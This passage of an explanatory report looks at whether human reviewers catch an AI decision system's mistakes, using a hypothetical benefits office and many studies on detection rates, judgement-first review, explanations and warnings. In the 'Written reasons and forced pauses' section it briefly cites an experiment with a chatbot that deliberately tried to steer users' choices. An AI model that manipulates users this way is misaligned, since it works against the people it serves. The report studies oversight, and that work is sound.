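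These are proposals without data. When asked why a rule exists, a language model may also invent a plausible reason. It would be safer for the caseworkers who write a step to record the reason beside it while they still remember it.

Much of the conflict eases if the office requires equal results but not identical steps. A seasonal worker and an office clerk with the same income should receive the same benefit, but a caseworker may need a phone call and three payslips to establish the seasonal worker's income, and only one payslip for the clerk's. The procedure can therefore fix the conditions for the benefit, the records and the right of appeal, while letting caseworkers choose how they establish the facts. The team leader could check whether this freedom is producing unequal results by giving the same ten files to several caseworkers. If they reach different decisions on the same facts,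 the rule needs tightening.

### Delay, old habits and absent applicants

Involving staff takes time. In Germany, companies must get the works council's agreement, through a procedure called co-determination, before they introduce almost any AI system. The law firm Freshfields estimates that this takes a few weeks to several months. Managers at Kaiser Permanente worried about losing speed, while union members argued that early involvement prevents delays by exposing design flaws before they become expensive. Both sides accepted that moving too fast could mean costly rework, but Kochan and colleagues report no measurements that would show whether early involvement causes or prevents delays overall.

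At the benefits office, delaying the AI system to involve caseworkers in the design would cost more than their time. Six caseworkers spending two full weeks on the design would cost €7,560 at €18 an hour. The system is supposed to save 20 minutes on each of 1,000 files a week, worth €6,000, so an eight-week delay would cost €48,000. If each wrong decision costs €400, the better procedure would have to prevent about 139 errors to recover both sums. If it prevented five a week, that would take about 28 weeks.

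A standing agreement can shorten the wait. CHRO Association's *A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026), written for employers, recommends agreeing on categories of AI use instead of named products, so that talks need not restart with every new tool. Regular meetings can also help, and contract language from the education union ISEA (2026) provides for a joint AI committee that meets at least quarterly, in paid working hours. The employers' toolkit also reports that acceptance is higher and workflows are smoother when works councils help introduce AI, although staff can readily accept a system that is wrong.

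Staff may also build their own habits and interests into the procedure. Managers at the chassis division feared that operators would adjust the warning thresholds to reduce their own maintenance work, and considered letting only a few "key users" make changes. Operators replied that key users would be too far from the machines. Herrmann prefers the bottom-up arrangement but accepts that it can lead to informal decisions nobody outside the team can follow. Testing changes on past cases offers some protection, as long as the team doesn't also decide which answers were right. If caseworkers have always demanded extra papers from self-employed applicants, a map of current practice will record that as a normal step. The office should judge the draft against outcomes someone else has decided, such as appeal rulings.

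The people whom the decisions affect may have no part in designing the work. Kaiser Permanente's task force has seats for unions and management, but the agreement lists none for patients. Staff in the talks raised patients' fears that their data would be misused, particularly in Black communities with historical reasons for distrust. But Kochan and colleagues observed that participants often linked their own uncertainty about AI to what they believed patients would feel.

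Caseworkers have the same limitation, because they know the applicants who phone but not those who gave up after a refusal they couldn't understand. The benefits office could pay former applicants and a local advice agency to help map the task and choose the past cases. The agency may know of wrong refusals that were never appealed and that the office still counts as correct.

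## Do reviewers catch the AI's mistakes?

Caseworkers who helped to write their procedure still have to notice when the AI's recommendation is wrong. The value of a review step depends on the detection rate, which is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that reviewers correct, and the false override rate, which is the share of its right outputs that they change.

### What review has to achieve

Suppose a decision has two possible answers, such as grant or refuse. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false override rate. Compared with following the AI every time, review gains this many correct decisions per case:

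*e* × *d* − (1 − *e*) × *f*

In the imaginary benefits office, the AI has an error rate of 5%, so it makes 50 wrong recommendations in the 1,000 files it handles each week. If caseworkers have a detection rate of 40% and a false override rate of 2%, they correct 20 of the wrong recommendations but also override 19 of the 950 correct ones. At 20 minutes a file, review takes 333 hours a week and produces a net gain of one correct decision.

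Review leaves the number of wrong decisions unchanged when the detection rate *d* equals *f* × (1 − *e*) / *e*, where *e* is the AI's error rate and *f* is the share of its correct decisions that reviewers wrongly overturn. Here that is 2% × 95/5, or 38%. Below this rate, review adds more errors than it removes. The rate has to be higher still to cover the caseworkers' pay, which at €18 an hour comes to €6,000 a week. If each wrong decision costs €400, review has to produce a net gain of 15 correct decisions a week, which takes a detection rate of 68% at 1,000 decisions a week.

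| AI's error rate | Detection rate needed to break even if reviewers spoil 1% of right outputs | Detection rate needed if they spoil 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 8% |
| 10% | 9% | 18% |
| 5% | 19% | 38% |
| 2% | 49% | 98% |
| 1% | 99% | Impossible |

The more accurate the AI, the harder it is for reviewers to improve on it. Cutting the false override rate from 2% to 1% would give the office 9.5 more correct decisions a week, as many as raising the detection rate from 40% to 59%.

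The formula gives all errors equal weight. If a wrong refusal does far more harm than a wrong grant, overturning refusals can be worthwhile even when most of those changes are mistaken.

People who plan a review step may assume that reviewers will correct most of the AI's errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of US food assistance, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that an AI flags for them, and tests values from 60% to 100%. Those reviewers know which cases to look at, whereas a caseworker checking a recommendation has to find the error in an output that the AI presents as correct.

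### Detection rates in experiments

Measured detection rates are much lower for that harder task. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues, who planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors who reviewed the drafts caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors.

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested grade that they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for all ten practice mammograms, then wrong for 12 of the next 40.

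| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall on the 40 images (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column weights the two rates by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. Accepting every suggestion would have given a score of 70%. On these figures, only the very experienced group did better, and only slightly. They corrected almost half of the wrong suggestions but also departed from nearly a fifth of the right ones.

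The radiologists did not grade the images without the AI's suggestions. They might have got some of the 12 images wrong anyway because they were hard, so the fall from 82.3% to 45.5% may overstate the effect of the AI.

A pilot study published in July 2026 included the missing baseline, readers' performance without AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers reviewed 60 cases unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. In the 14 cases where the AI had missed a cancer, the median reader found 71% of the cancers unaided and 39% with the AI. Eye-tracking cameras showed that readers' gaze settled slightly less often, and more briefly, on these images.

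By contrast, readers did better with the AI on cases where it raised a false alarm, correctly clearing 39% of them compared with 21% unaided. They therefore corrected the same share of the AI's misses and false alarms, although the AI had made them worse at catching the misses. A detection rate alone can't show whether the AI caused the remaining mistakes. The size of both effects is uncertain because the study had ten readers and a test set full of errors.

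### Discrimination that reviewers knew about

The Joint Research Centre's hiring and lending experiment tested whether professionals would resist an AI they knew could discriminate. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and play a game in which they could return borrowed money. Then 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these people. The professionals' pay depended on how one of the people they chose had performed.

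Some of the professionals worked without AI. Others saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those who saw the generic model's grades that relying on them might lead to discrimination.

The professionals treated the two models alike and gave neither much weight. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. They still absorbed some of the generic model's bias. Professionals without AI tended to favour women, while those with the generic model discriminated against them.

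EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the Joint Research Centre, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that conclusion for people who base their choice on a short table of facts. It does not show how often reviewers catch the AI's mistakes, because an applicant whom the generic model favoured may have been the better performer.

Recruiters who could search for candidates themselves did better in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026). When they chose from an AI's recommendations, their choices scored 0.791 on a measure of gender fairness, while the recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. Their manual searches scored 0.813, so oversight closed most of the gap between the AI's recommendations and manual search.

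### Doctors and a classification that was always wrong

Sometimes all of an AI's outputs are wrong for the same reason, and reviewers could discover this by watching results. To test whether doctors do, Vinas, Blanco and Matute asked 105 doctors to treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease (*Doctors vs. Algorithms*, PLOS Digital Health, July 2026). An AI had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to the drug and half less sensitive. The labels did not predict how well the drug worked, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with it and 20% without it.

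The doctors saw the outcome after each decision but still gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct answer was 50 for both.

The doctors' own decisions made the mistake harder to see. At those rates, a typical doctor in the first group treated about 27 patients and saw 19 recover, while a typical doctor in the second treated only 17 and saw 12 recover. About 70% of treated patients recovered in both groups, but the drug seems to produce more recoveries in the first group if nobody works out the percentages.

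In a second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug had no effect, since 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Doctors rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for one group and 47.2 for the other, although the correct rating was zero.

Vinas and colleagues interpret this cautiously, because the doctors had no patient histories and no medical knowledge of the invented disease, and nobody told them whether the AI had passed any tests. Following its labels at first was reasonable. Their final ratings are harder to defend, because by then they had seen 60 outcomes.

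This is a reason for the benefits office not to rely on caseworkers to find a fault that runs through many files. Each caseworker sees one file at a time and rarely learns how a case turned out. The team leader should count the results for each type of applicant and show caseworkers the proportions.

### Where staff did correct the AI

The strongest evidence in favour of reviewers comes from a computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff on the county's child-protection hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016 a tool gave most reports a risk score from 1 to 20, based on administrative records. It labelled the highest-risk reports "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to leave these uninvestigated. The county later discovered that the tool had been misreading some records and showing incorrect scores.

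De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made. Staff investigated 66% of all reports that the tool labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. They were better at spotting risks that the tool had underestimated. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the rest.

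The visits that followed suggest that staff had good reasons. Of the reports they investigated in that range, the county went on to provide services in more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

The staff used the tool's score and overrode it when they knew better. After the tool arrived, they investigated 71% of the reports that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58% before. This increase is evidence that they did not avoid the tool's mistakes simply by ignoring it.

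De-Arteaga and colleagues offer three likely explanations. Staff knew what the caller had said, which the score left out. They could open the county's records, which were correct even when the tool misread them. They had also learned the job without a score. The study used past decisions, so it can't show which of these mattered most. The recalculated score was also only a prediction, so 57% is not a true measure of error.

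*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 4,681 child protection cases in which teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. For a randomly chosen set of families, the teams could also consult an algorithm's score, and they did in at least 73% of decisions. Children in those families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

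The score summarised a family's history, so the team could give more attention to the new allegation. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score probably did better than the algorithm would have done alone, though the trial could not test this by letting the algorithm decide. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports another randomised trial, with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors with a risk score directed more help to the children at highest risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell.

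These trials show that staff and an algorithm can work well together, but they do not measure how often staff catch the algorithm's mistakes. An algorithm can improve decisions on average even when staff miss most of its mistakes.

Staff may also avoid the AI's errors because they give its output little weight, though they then gain little from it when it is right. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) studied transcripts of team discussions about 207 reports in Douglas County, Colorado. Teams explained away scores that differed from their own view, and only twice changed a decision because of a high score. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) examined about 130,000 observations from another county and found that a similar tool had modest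 effects, which faded over time.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail decisions in a US city by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. An office that averaged its reviewers' results would miss this kind of difference.

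### Why detection rates differ

The child-protection staff had information that the AI lacked. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw the same few facts as the AI, and so did the radiologists, apart from what they could spot by eye. The tasks also differed in other ways, so comparing these studies doesn't prove that the extra information mattered, but the comparison is consistent with the case for letting caseworkers phone applicants.

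As an AI improves, its remaining errors can also become harder to see. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, asked 801 untrained volunteers whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The pairs included false matches made by four commercial face recognition systems. At the loosest setting studied, a system wrongly matches between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of different people, and at the strictest, at most one in 100,000.

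The volunteers were less likely to spot the false matches that the systems still made at stricter settings, because those faces looked more alike. The volunteers never saw the systems' answers, so automation bias cannot explain the result. In the formula, a stricter setting lowers both the AI's error rate and the detection rate. Volunteers also found some systems' mistakes easier to spot than others', even though the four systems were about equally accurate. A buyer could therefore test which system's errors its own staff can spot.

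Rare errors also give reviewers less reason to look. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example in which checking one line of a financial statement takes three minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours. A full check of nine lines takes 27 minutes, so it saves time on average only if the chance of an error is above 27/600, or 4.5%. Below that, skipping the full check is sensible. The paper tested its theory on an AI reviewer instead of people, but Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* found something similar with recruiters. Those who worked with a lower-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their performance, an effect that came from the more experienced recruiters.

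Omissions are also harder to check than errors that appear in the text, a distinction that *From Process to Evidence* (2026) draws in a paper on legal AI. A lawyer can look up an invented citation, but has to redo the research to find a missing precedent, because nothing in the draft points to it. At the benefits office, a caseworker can compare a misread income figure with the payslip, but the AI's reasons contain no sign of an exemption that it never considered.

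The mammography pilot fits this distinction, since readers did worse when the AI had failed to mark something. In Biro's study, however, doctors caught omissions at about the same rate as factual errors. Both rates were low, so perhaps the doctors were not checking closely enough for the type of error to matter.

A reviewer with five minutes can't redo a file that takes 40 minutes to decide from scratch. Older studies that De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise found that time pressure and complex tasks may make people rely more on automated advice. None of the experiments described here varied the time that reviewers had, so they don't show how many more mistakes reviewers would miss if the office cut a review from 20 minutes to five.

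Incentives affect which mistakes reviewers are willing to risk. Albright studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in only some cases. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in borderline cases. This fits the idea that a judge who follows a recommendation expects less blame if the defendant reoffends. The EDPS notes that reviewers may also avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right.

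Paying people for accuracy does not seem to be enough. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study earned more if they chose well, but still followed the AI too little. In interviews afterwards, they said they lacked feedback on their own results and the AI's. Without such feedback, an incentive to be accurate is of limited use. They also said they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

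### What field data would settle the question

The experiments show that reviewers can miss many errors, but not how many they miss at work. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) judges that the evidence of harm comes from single or limited studies. In one of these, doctors trained in using AI still followed its wrong advice. This evidence does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

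Large amounts of workplace data do not by themselves show whether reviewers catch the AI's mistakes. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists through 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged in the first year, and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or stopped checking. The data fit both explanations because nobody had independently established which scans showed a clot, and only 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days.

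Checking whether reviewers catch the AI's mistakes still requires a correct answer for each sampled case, from people who have seen neither the AI's output nor the reviewer's decision. The benefits office could get these answers more easily than a hospital or a court, because whether an applicant qualifies does not depend on what the office decided. In court cases, nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have reoffended if released.

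To find out whether review is more accurate than the AI alone, the office needs correct answers only for the files where caseworkers overrode the AI. When a caseworker accepts a recommendation, the outcome is the same as it would have been without review. When there are only two possible answers, review therefore improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right. At the rates assumed earlier, there would be 39 overrides a week, and deciding them again at €12 a file would cost €468. After four weeks the office would have 156 overrides, enough to distinguish a success rate of 60% from one of 50%.

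The detection rate is harder to measure, because the errors that caseworkers missed are among the 961 files they accepted. Only 30 of those files are wrong, so a random sample of 200 would contain about six errors. A second caseworker with the usual 4% error rate would also wrongly disagree with about eight of the correct decisions in the sample, which is more than the number of real errors. Whenever the second caseworker disagrees, a panel that can contact the applicant should decide the case.

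The office should also give caseworkers some randomly chosen files without the AI's recommendation. Their error rate on those files would show whether the AI helps them, and whether they would have caught some of its mistakes if they had not seen its answer. The system can still record what it would have recommended, so no applicant has to receive an unreviewed AI decision for this comparison.

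## Does deciding before seeing the AI's answer protect judgement?

If caseworkers decide a few files without the AI's recommendation, the office learns how well they do alone. Under some procedures, reviewers start this way on every file, recording their own view before they see the AI's answer and make the final decision. Herrmann includes this judgement-first order among the practices for keeping staff involved. It is meant to let reviewers form a view before the AI's answer can influence them.

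### The reasoning behind the order

Anchoring is the tendency of a first figure or opinion to pull later judgements towards it. A caseworker who sees the AI's recommendation to refuse before opening the papers may read them for grounds to refuse. If caseworkers have to decide first, they must search the papers for evidence. They can then compare their view with the AI's, and have a reason to look again if the two differ.

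Seeing the AI's answer first can also keep people from saying they are unsure. In one of the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with no money at stake declined to answer 35% of the time without AI advice on the screen and 1% of the time with it. With money at stake, participants who saw the advice still declined only 7% of the time. At the benefits office, a caseworker who would have sent an unclear file to the team leader might accept the recommendation instead.

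Researchers class deciding before seeing the AI's answer as a form of cognitive forcing, an idea from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt quick conclusions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They argued that people rarely examine each recommendation and instead decide whether to follow the AI based on a general impression of it.

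The study's 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and tried to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from about ten options. A simulated AI identified it correctly 75% of the time. Some participants immediately saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation, sometimes with its confidence as well. Others used one of three forcing designs: they answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

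| Condition | Right ingredient, all questions | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI with explanation, with or without confidence | 56% | 8% |
| AI with cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

Forcing helped people resist the AI's wrong suggestions, but they still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy was about the same with or without forcing. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding before seeing the AI's answer works better than the other two. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex to use.

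### Heart sounds and a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested the order of deciding and seeing the AI's answer, using an AI that got steadily worse. Their 48 participants were 11 experienced physicians, 19 resident physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, saw a visual display of each, and classified them as normal or abnormal.

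Half the participants saw the AI's answer before the recording. The other half classified the sound and rated their confidence, then saw the AI's answer and could replay the recording and change their minds. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had set its answers to be right for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. They also paired each of the last ten sounds with the image of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was badly wrong.

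Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, the judgement-first group got 52% right and the group that saw the AI's answer first got 65%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, so every mistake meant agreeing with the AI, and these figures are also the percentages of AI errors that participants detected.

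The judgement-first group's unassisted answers did not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks, and from the second block on they were more accurate than the group's final answers. Participants formed an independent judgement, as the procedure intends, but too often abandoned it after seeing the AI's answer.

Only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had got worse, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Participants' confidence in their own answers dropped sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the system.

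The trial is weaker evidence against deciding before seeing the AI's answer than the 13-point gap suggests. Each group had only 24 people, and their scores varied widely. The 95% confidence interval for the gap, calculated from the reported averages and spreads, is roughly −2 to 27 points. The effect of the order changed significantly across the blocks, but the blocks always came in the same sequence, so fatigue or practice may have contributed. The mismatch of sound and image began when the AI's accuracy reached zero, so the researchers can't tell which of the two produced the pattern in the last block.

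They also point out that real faults may be subtler than this one, or may come and go. The participants had no patient to examine and no other clinical information, whereas a caseworker can phone the applicant. The trial still undermines the assumption that an independent first answer is enough to protect the final one.

### When the AI is usually right

Anchoring on an AI's answer does less harm when the answer is good. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, asked 70 US doctors to diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group answered first, using ordinary reference sources, and then saw the AI's analysis, while the other had the analysis from the start.

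The doctors who answered first scored 75% alone and 82% after seeing the AI's analysis. Those who saw it from the start scored 85%. That 3-point difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The doctors who started with the AI did better by 8.9 points (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts that matter most for treatment. The AI alone averaged 87%, so its influence usually pulled doctors towards a good answer.

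The researchers planted no errors, so the trial provides little evidence about protection from wrong advice. It does show that seeing a good AI's answer late can be a disadvantage. AI advice could do harm even when doctors answered first. Their scores on diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases, though they rose in 52.

Everett and colleagues also found that the AI anchored on the doctors' answers. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the system, which had instructions to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. An office that wants a second opinion should therefore not give the AI the caseworker's view.

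### Good and bad advice in one trial

The best evidence for deciding before seeing the AI's answer comes from an experiment that mixed good and bad advice. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) studied 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. They chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in each of 12 classroom scenarios. Participants in the two AI groups received six sound recommendations and six misleading ones. One scenario described a pupil who rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading recommendation was to call on pupils at random, on the grounds that the pupil's silence showed a lack of engagement.

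| Recommendation | Both plan and reason right, judgement first | Both right, AI's answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Sound | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy by 16.2 points when the advice was misleading. When the advice was sound, accuracy was 1 point lower. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a bigger loss.

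How much an office would gain depends on how often its AI is wrong. Half of the recommendations in this trial were misleading, and at that rate the gain is 7.6 points overall. At the benefits office the AI is wrong in only 5% of cases. If the same differences applied there, caseworkers would correctly decide about eight more of the 50 files with wrong recommendations but about nine or ten fewer of the 950 with correct ones, so the total would barely change. Whether the step is worth having there depends on the small loss on correct recommendations, which Yan couldn't distinguish from chance. If the true loss is zero, the office would gain eight correct decisions a week.

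These figures are a rough guide at best. The right answers were those a panel of experts preferred. Only the group that saw the AI's answer first was prompted to reread the scenario, so order was not the only difference between the two groups' procedures. Yan also assigned participants to groups without concealing the allocation.

The trainee teachers may have held on to their judgements better than the heart-sound participants because they had to choose a reason as well as a plan, which gave them more to compare with the AI's recommendation. It may also have helped that their AI was unreliable from the start, while the heart-sound participants had first worked with one that was nearly always right. The heart-sound participants' experience is closer to that of a caseworker in the benefits office, who may see 19 correct recommendations for every wrong one.

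### Explanations

A procedure can also require the system to explain its recommendations. In the meal experiment, people who were given an explanation resisted very few wrong suggestions, and in the antidepressant experiment that the EDPS cites, a limited explanation made a wrong recommendation more harmful. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people may take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence without checking its content.

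De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, found the opposite in two simpler tasks. Participants looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. Some received only part of the explanation, to encourage them to work out the rest. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it further.

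The effort of checking may explain the difference. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises research in which people relied less on an AI when verifying its answer took less effort than doing the task themselves. Anyone can check a proposed path by adding up its distances. Likewise, a caseworker can check "refused because monthly income is €2,400" against the payslip if the screen links the figure to the document, but "refused because of income pattern" gives them nothing to check.

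The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) concludes that the correctness of the AI's advice affected clinicians more consistently than explanations did. Wrong advice lowered their performance in nine of the ten studies that tested it.

### Confidence signals

A confidence signal can direct attention to doubtful cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one with 72 doctors trained in AI. The doctors assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the recommendations.

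Half the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light-style colour. The rating averaged the assessments of three language models from different families. Doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

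This result is more encouraging than the heart-sound trial's, and the doctors did not have to decide first. But Qazi and colleagues tested the overall accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so the whole benefit may have come from the light. The heart-sound participants also had an overall figure, and it may have led them to trust the AI too much once it began to fail. Half of the recommendations the doctors saw were wrong, so a warning light had many more chances to help than it would at the benefits office.

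The office could base its own light on the AI's calibrated chance of error. With the figures from the routing example, a red light on the 200 most doubtful files would mark 42 of the week's 50 wrong recommendations. The other eight, including most of the errors on seasonal workers' payslips, would get a green light, which might lead caseworkers to check those files less carefully. A light based on other AI models has the same weakness if all the models misread the payslips in the same way.

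Displaying the AI's confidence as a percentage also made no significant difference in the meal experiment. However, *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* cites a finding that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduce reliance on wrong answers, though the effect depends on the phrase.

### Written reasons and forced pauses

Another common step is to make the reviewer write something in a box before continuing. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested this with 150 people who planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer their choices. Without a warning, they followed its suggestions 72% of the time. A warning they could dismiss reduced this to 54%. When they also had to write a response to the warning, they followed the suggestions 63% of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate without a warning.

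With 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, and resisting pressure from a chatbot is a different task from checking a benefits decision. But the experiment gives no reason to think that compulsory writing improves checking. One untested explanation in the paper is that people who must write about a choice start to justify it. A caseworker who has already seen "refuse" could start to justify that answer, whereas the trainee teachers chose their reasons before they saw the AI's. The benefits office still needs short reasons for its records, but it shouldn't rely on them to catch errors.

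Pauses may work better when they are selective. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people made better final decisions if they had to stop and consider the advice when their trust in the AI was high. When their trust was low, a delay with an "AI is thinking" message did not make them more willing to use good advice. A pause on every file would also slow down caseworkers who are already careful.

### What judgement first costs

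Deciding before seeing the AI's answer takes time, and may do harm when there isn't enough of it. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people seven documents about a polluted water supply and asked them to write a reasoned decision. With 30 minutes, people who began alone tended to write better essays than those who had a chatbot from the start, but with ten minutes the result reversed. The chatbot answered questions and didn't recommend a decision, so the study is only loosely comparable to the benefits office. Still, an office that allows five minutes a file should not expect much from a rushed first judgement.

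In the diagnosis trial, doctors who answered first took an average of 57 seconds longer per case, or 92 seconds when the researchers left out six participants who had not followed the instructions. Only the second difference was statistically significant. However, all the doctors had to work through the case, whether or not they answered first. At the benefits office, making a full independent decision on every file would cancel the 20 minutes per file that the AI system is supposed to save, worth €6,000 a week in total.

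A lighter version would have the caseworker read the papers, record "grant" or "refuse" with one reason, and then see the recommendation. If this added three minutes a file, it would cost €900 a week. At €400 for each wrong decision, the step would cover its cost only if it prevented at least three more errors a week than it caused. The trainee teachers' results, applied to this office, are consistent with anything from slightly more errors to eight fewer a week.

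### What it may still be good for

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer can be worthwhile even if it doesn't make the final decisions more accurate. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that it may help preserve diagnostic skill, because people keep making the decision themselves. It also leaves a record of what the reviewer thought before the AI's answer could influence them.

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026) reports 1,300 assessments of ear images in which clinicians recorded a diagnosis before and after seeing the AI's. This record, unlike a log of final diagnoses alone, shows how the clinicians changed their answers. They corrected 384 initial errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI had agreed with the clinician's first, correct diagnosis, so its advice did not cause the error.

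Neither benefit requires the step on every file. The benefits office could use it for a random 50 files a week, which at an extra 20 minutes each would cost €300:

1. Selection. The system chooses the files at random and hides the recommendation until the caseworker has recorded a decision and the main reason for it.
2. Separation. The system locks the first decision. The AI does not receive it.
3. Changes. A caseworker who changes the decision after seeing the recommendation records the fact or document that justified the change.
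4. Time. Each of these files counts as two towards the daily maximum.

With ten caseworkers, each would decide about five files a week this way. After ten weeks, the office would have 500 unaided decisions to check against the correct answers and compare with the final decisions. It could later use the unaided decisions, if they are right, as data to improve the AI.

### A trial that would settle its value

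To find out whether caseworkers should judge every file before seeing the AI's answer, the office would need a trial in ordinary work, with an AI that is usually right. It could randomly assign each file in a caseworker's queue to be judged before or after the AI's answer is shown, so that differences between careful and careless caseworkers don't skew the comparison. It should record the time each file takes, and measure the detection rate and the false override rate separately, because judging first may improve one and worsen the other.

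Measuring the detection rate takes the most data. To have an 80% chance of noticing a rise from 40% to 50%, the office would need about 385 wrong recommendations under each order, or 770 in all. It can't identify that many among its real files without deciding thousands of them again, but it could use test cases. At 25 test cases a week, the trial would take about 31 weeks, and caseworkers would see a wrong recommendation in about 7% of files instead of 5%. Several offices with the same system could finish sooner by sharing the work.

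To measure the false override rate, the office would decide every overridden file again, as it would to check whether review is worthwhile at all. It could then put a value on the errors prevented when caseworkers judge a file before seeing the AI's answer, subtract the value lost when this leads them to overturn correct recommendations, and see whether the remainder justifies the extra time.

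## Does training help, and do skills last?

Caseworkers must be able to recognise a faulty recommendation, whatever order of steps they follow. Most procedures leave this to training. That works only if training changes how people respond to wrong advice, and if caseworkers keep their own skills through years in which the AI does most of the work.

### What staff have to learn

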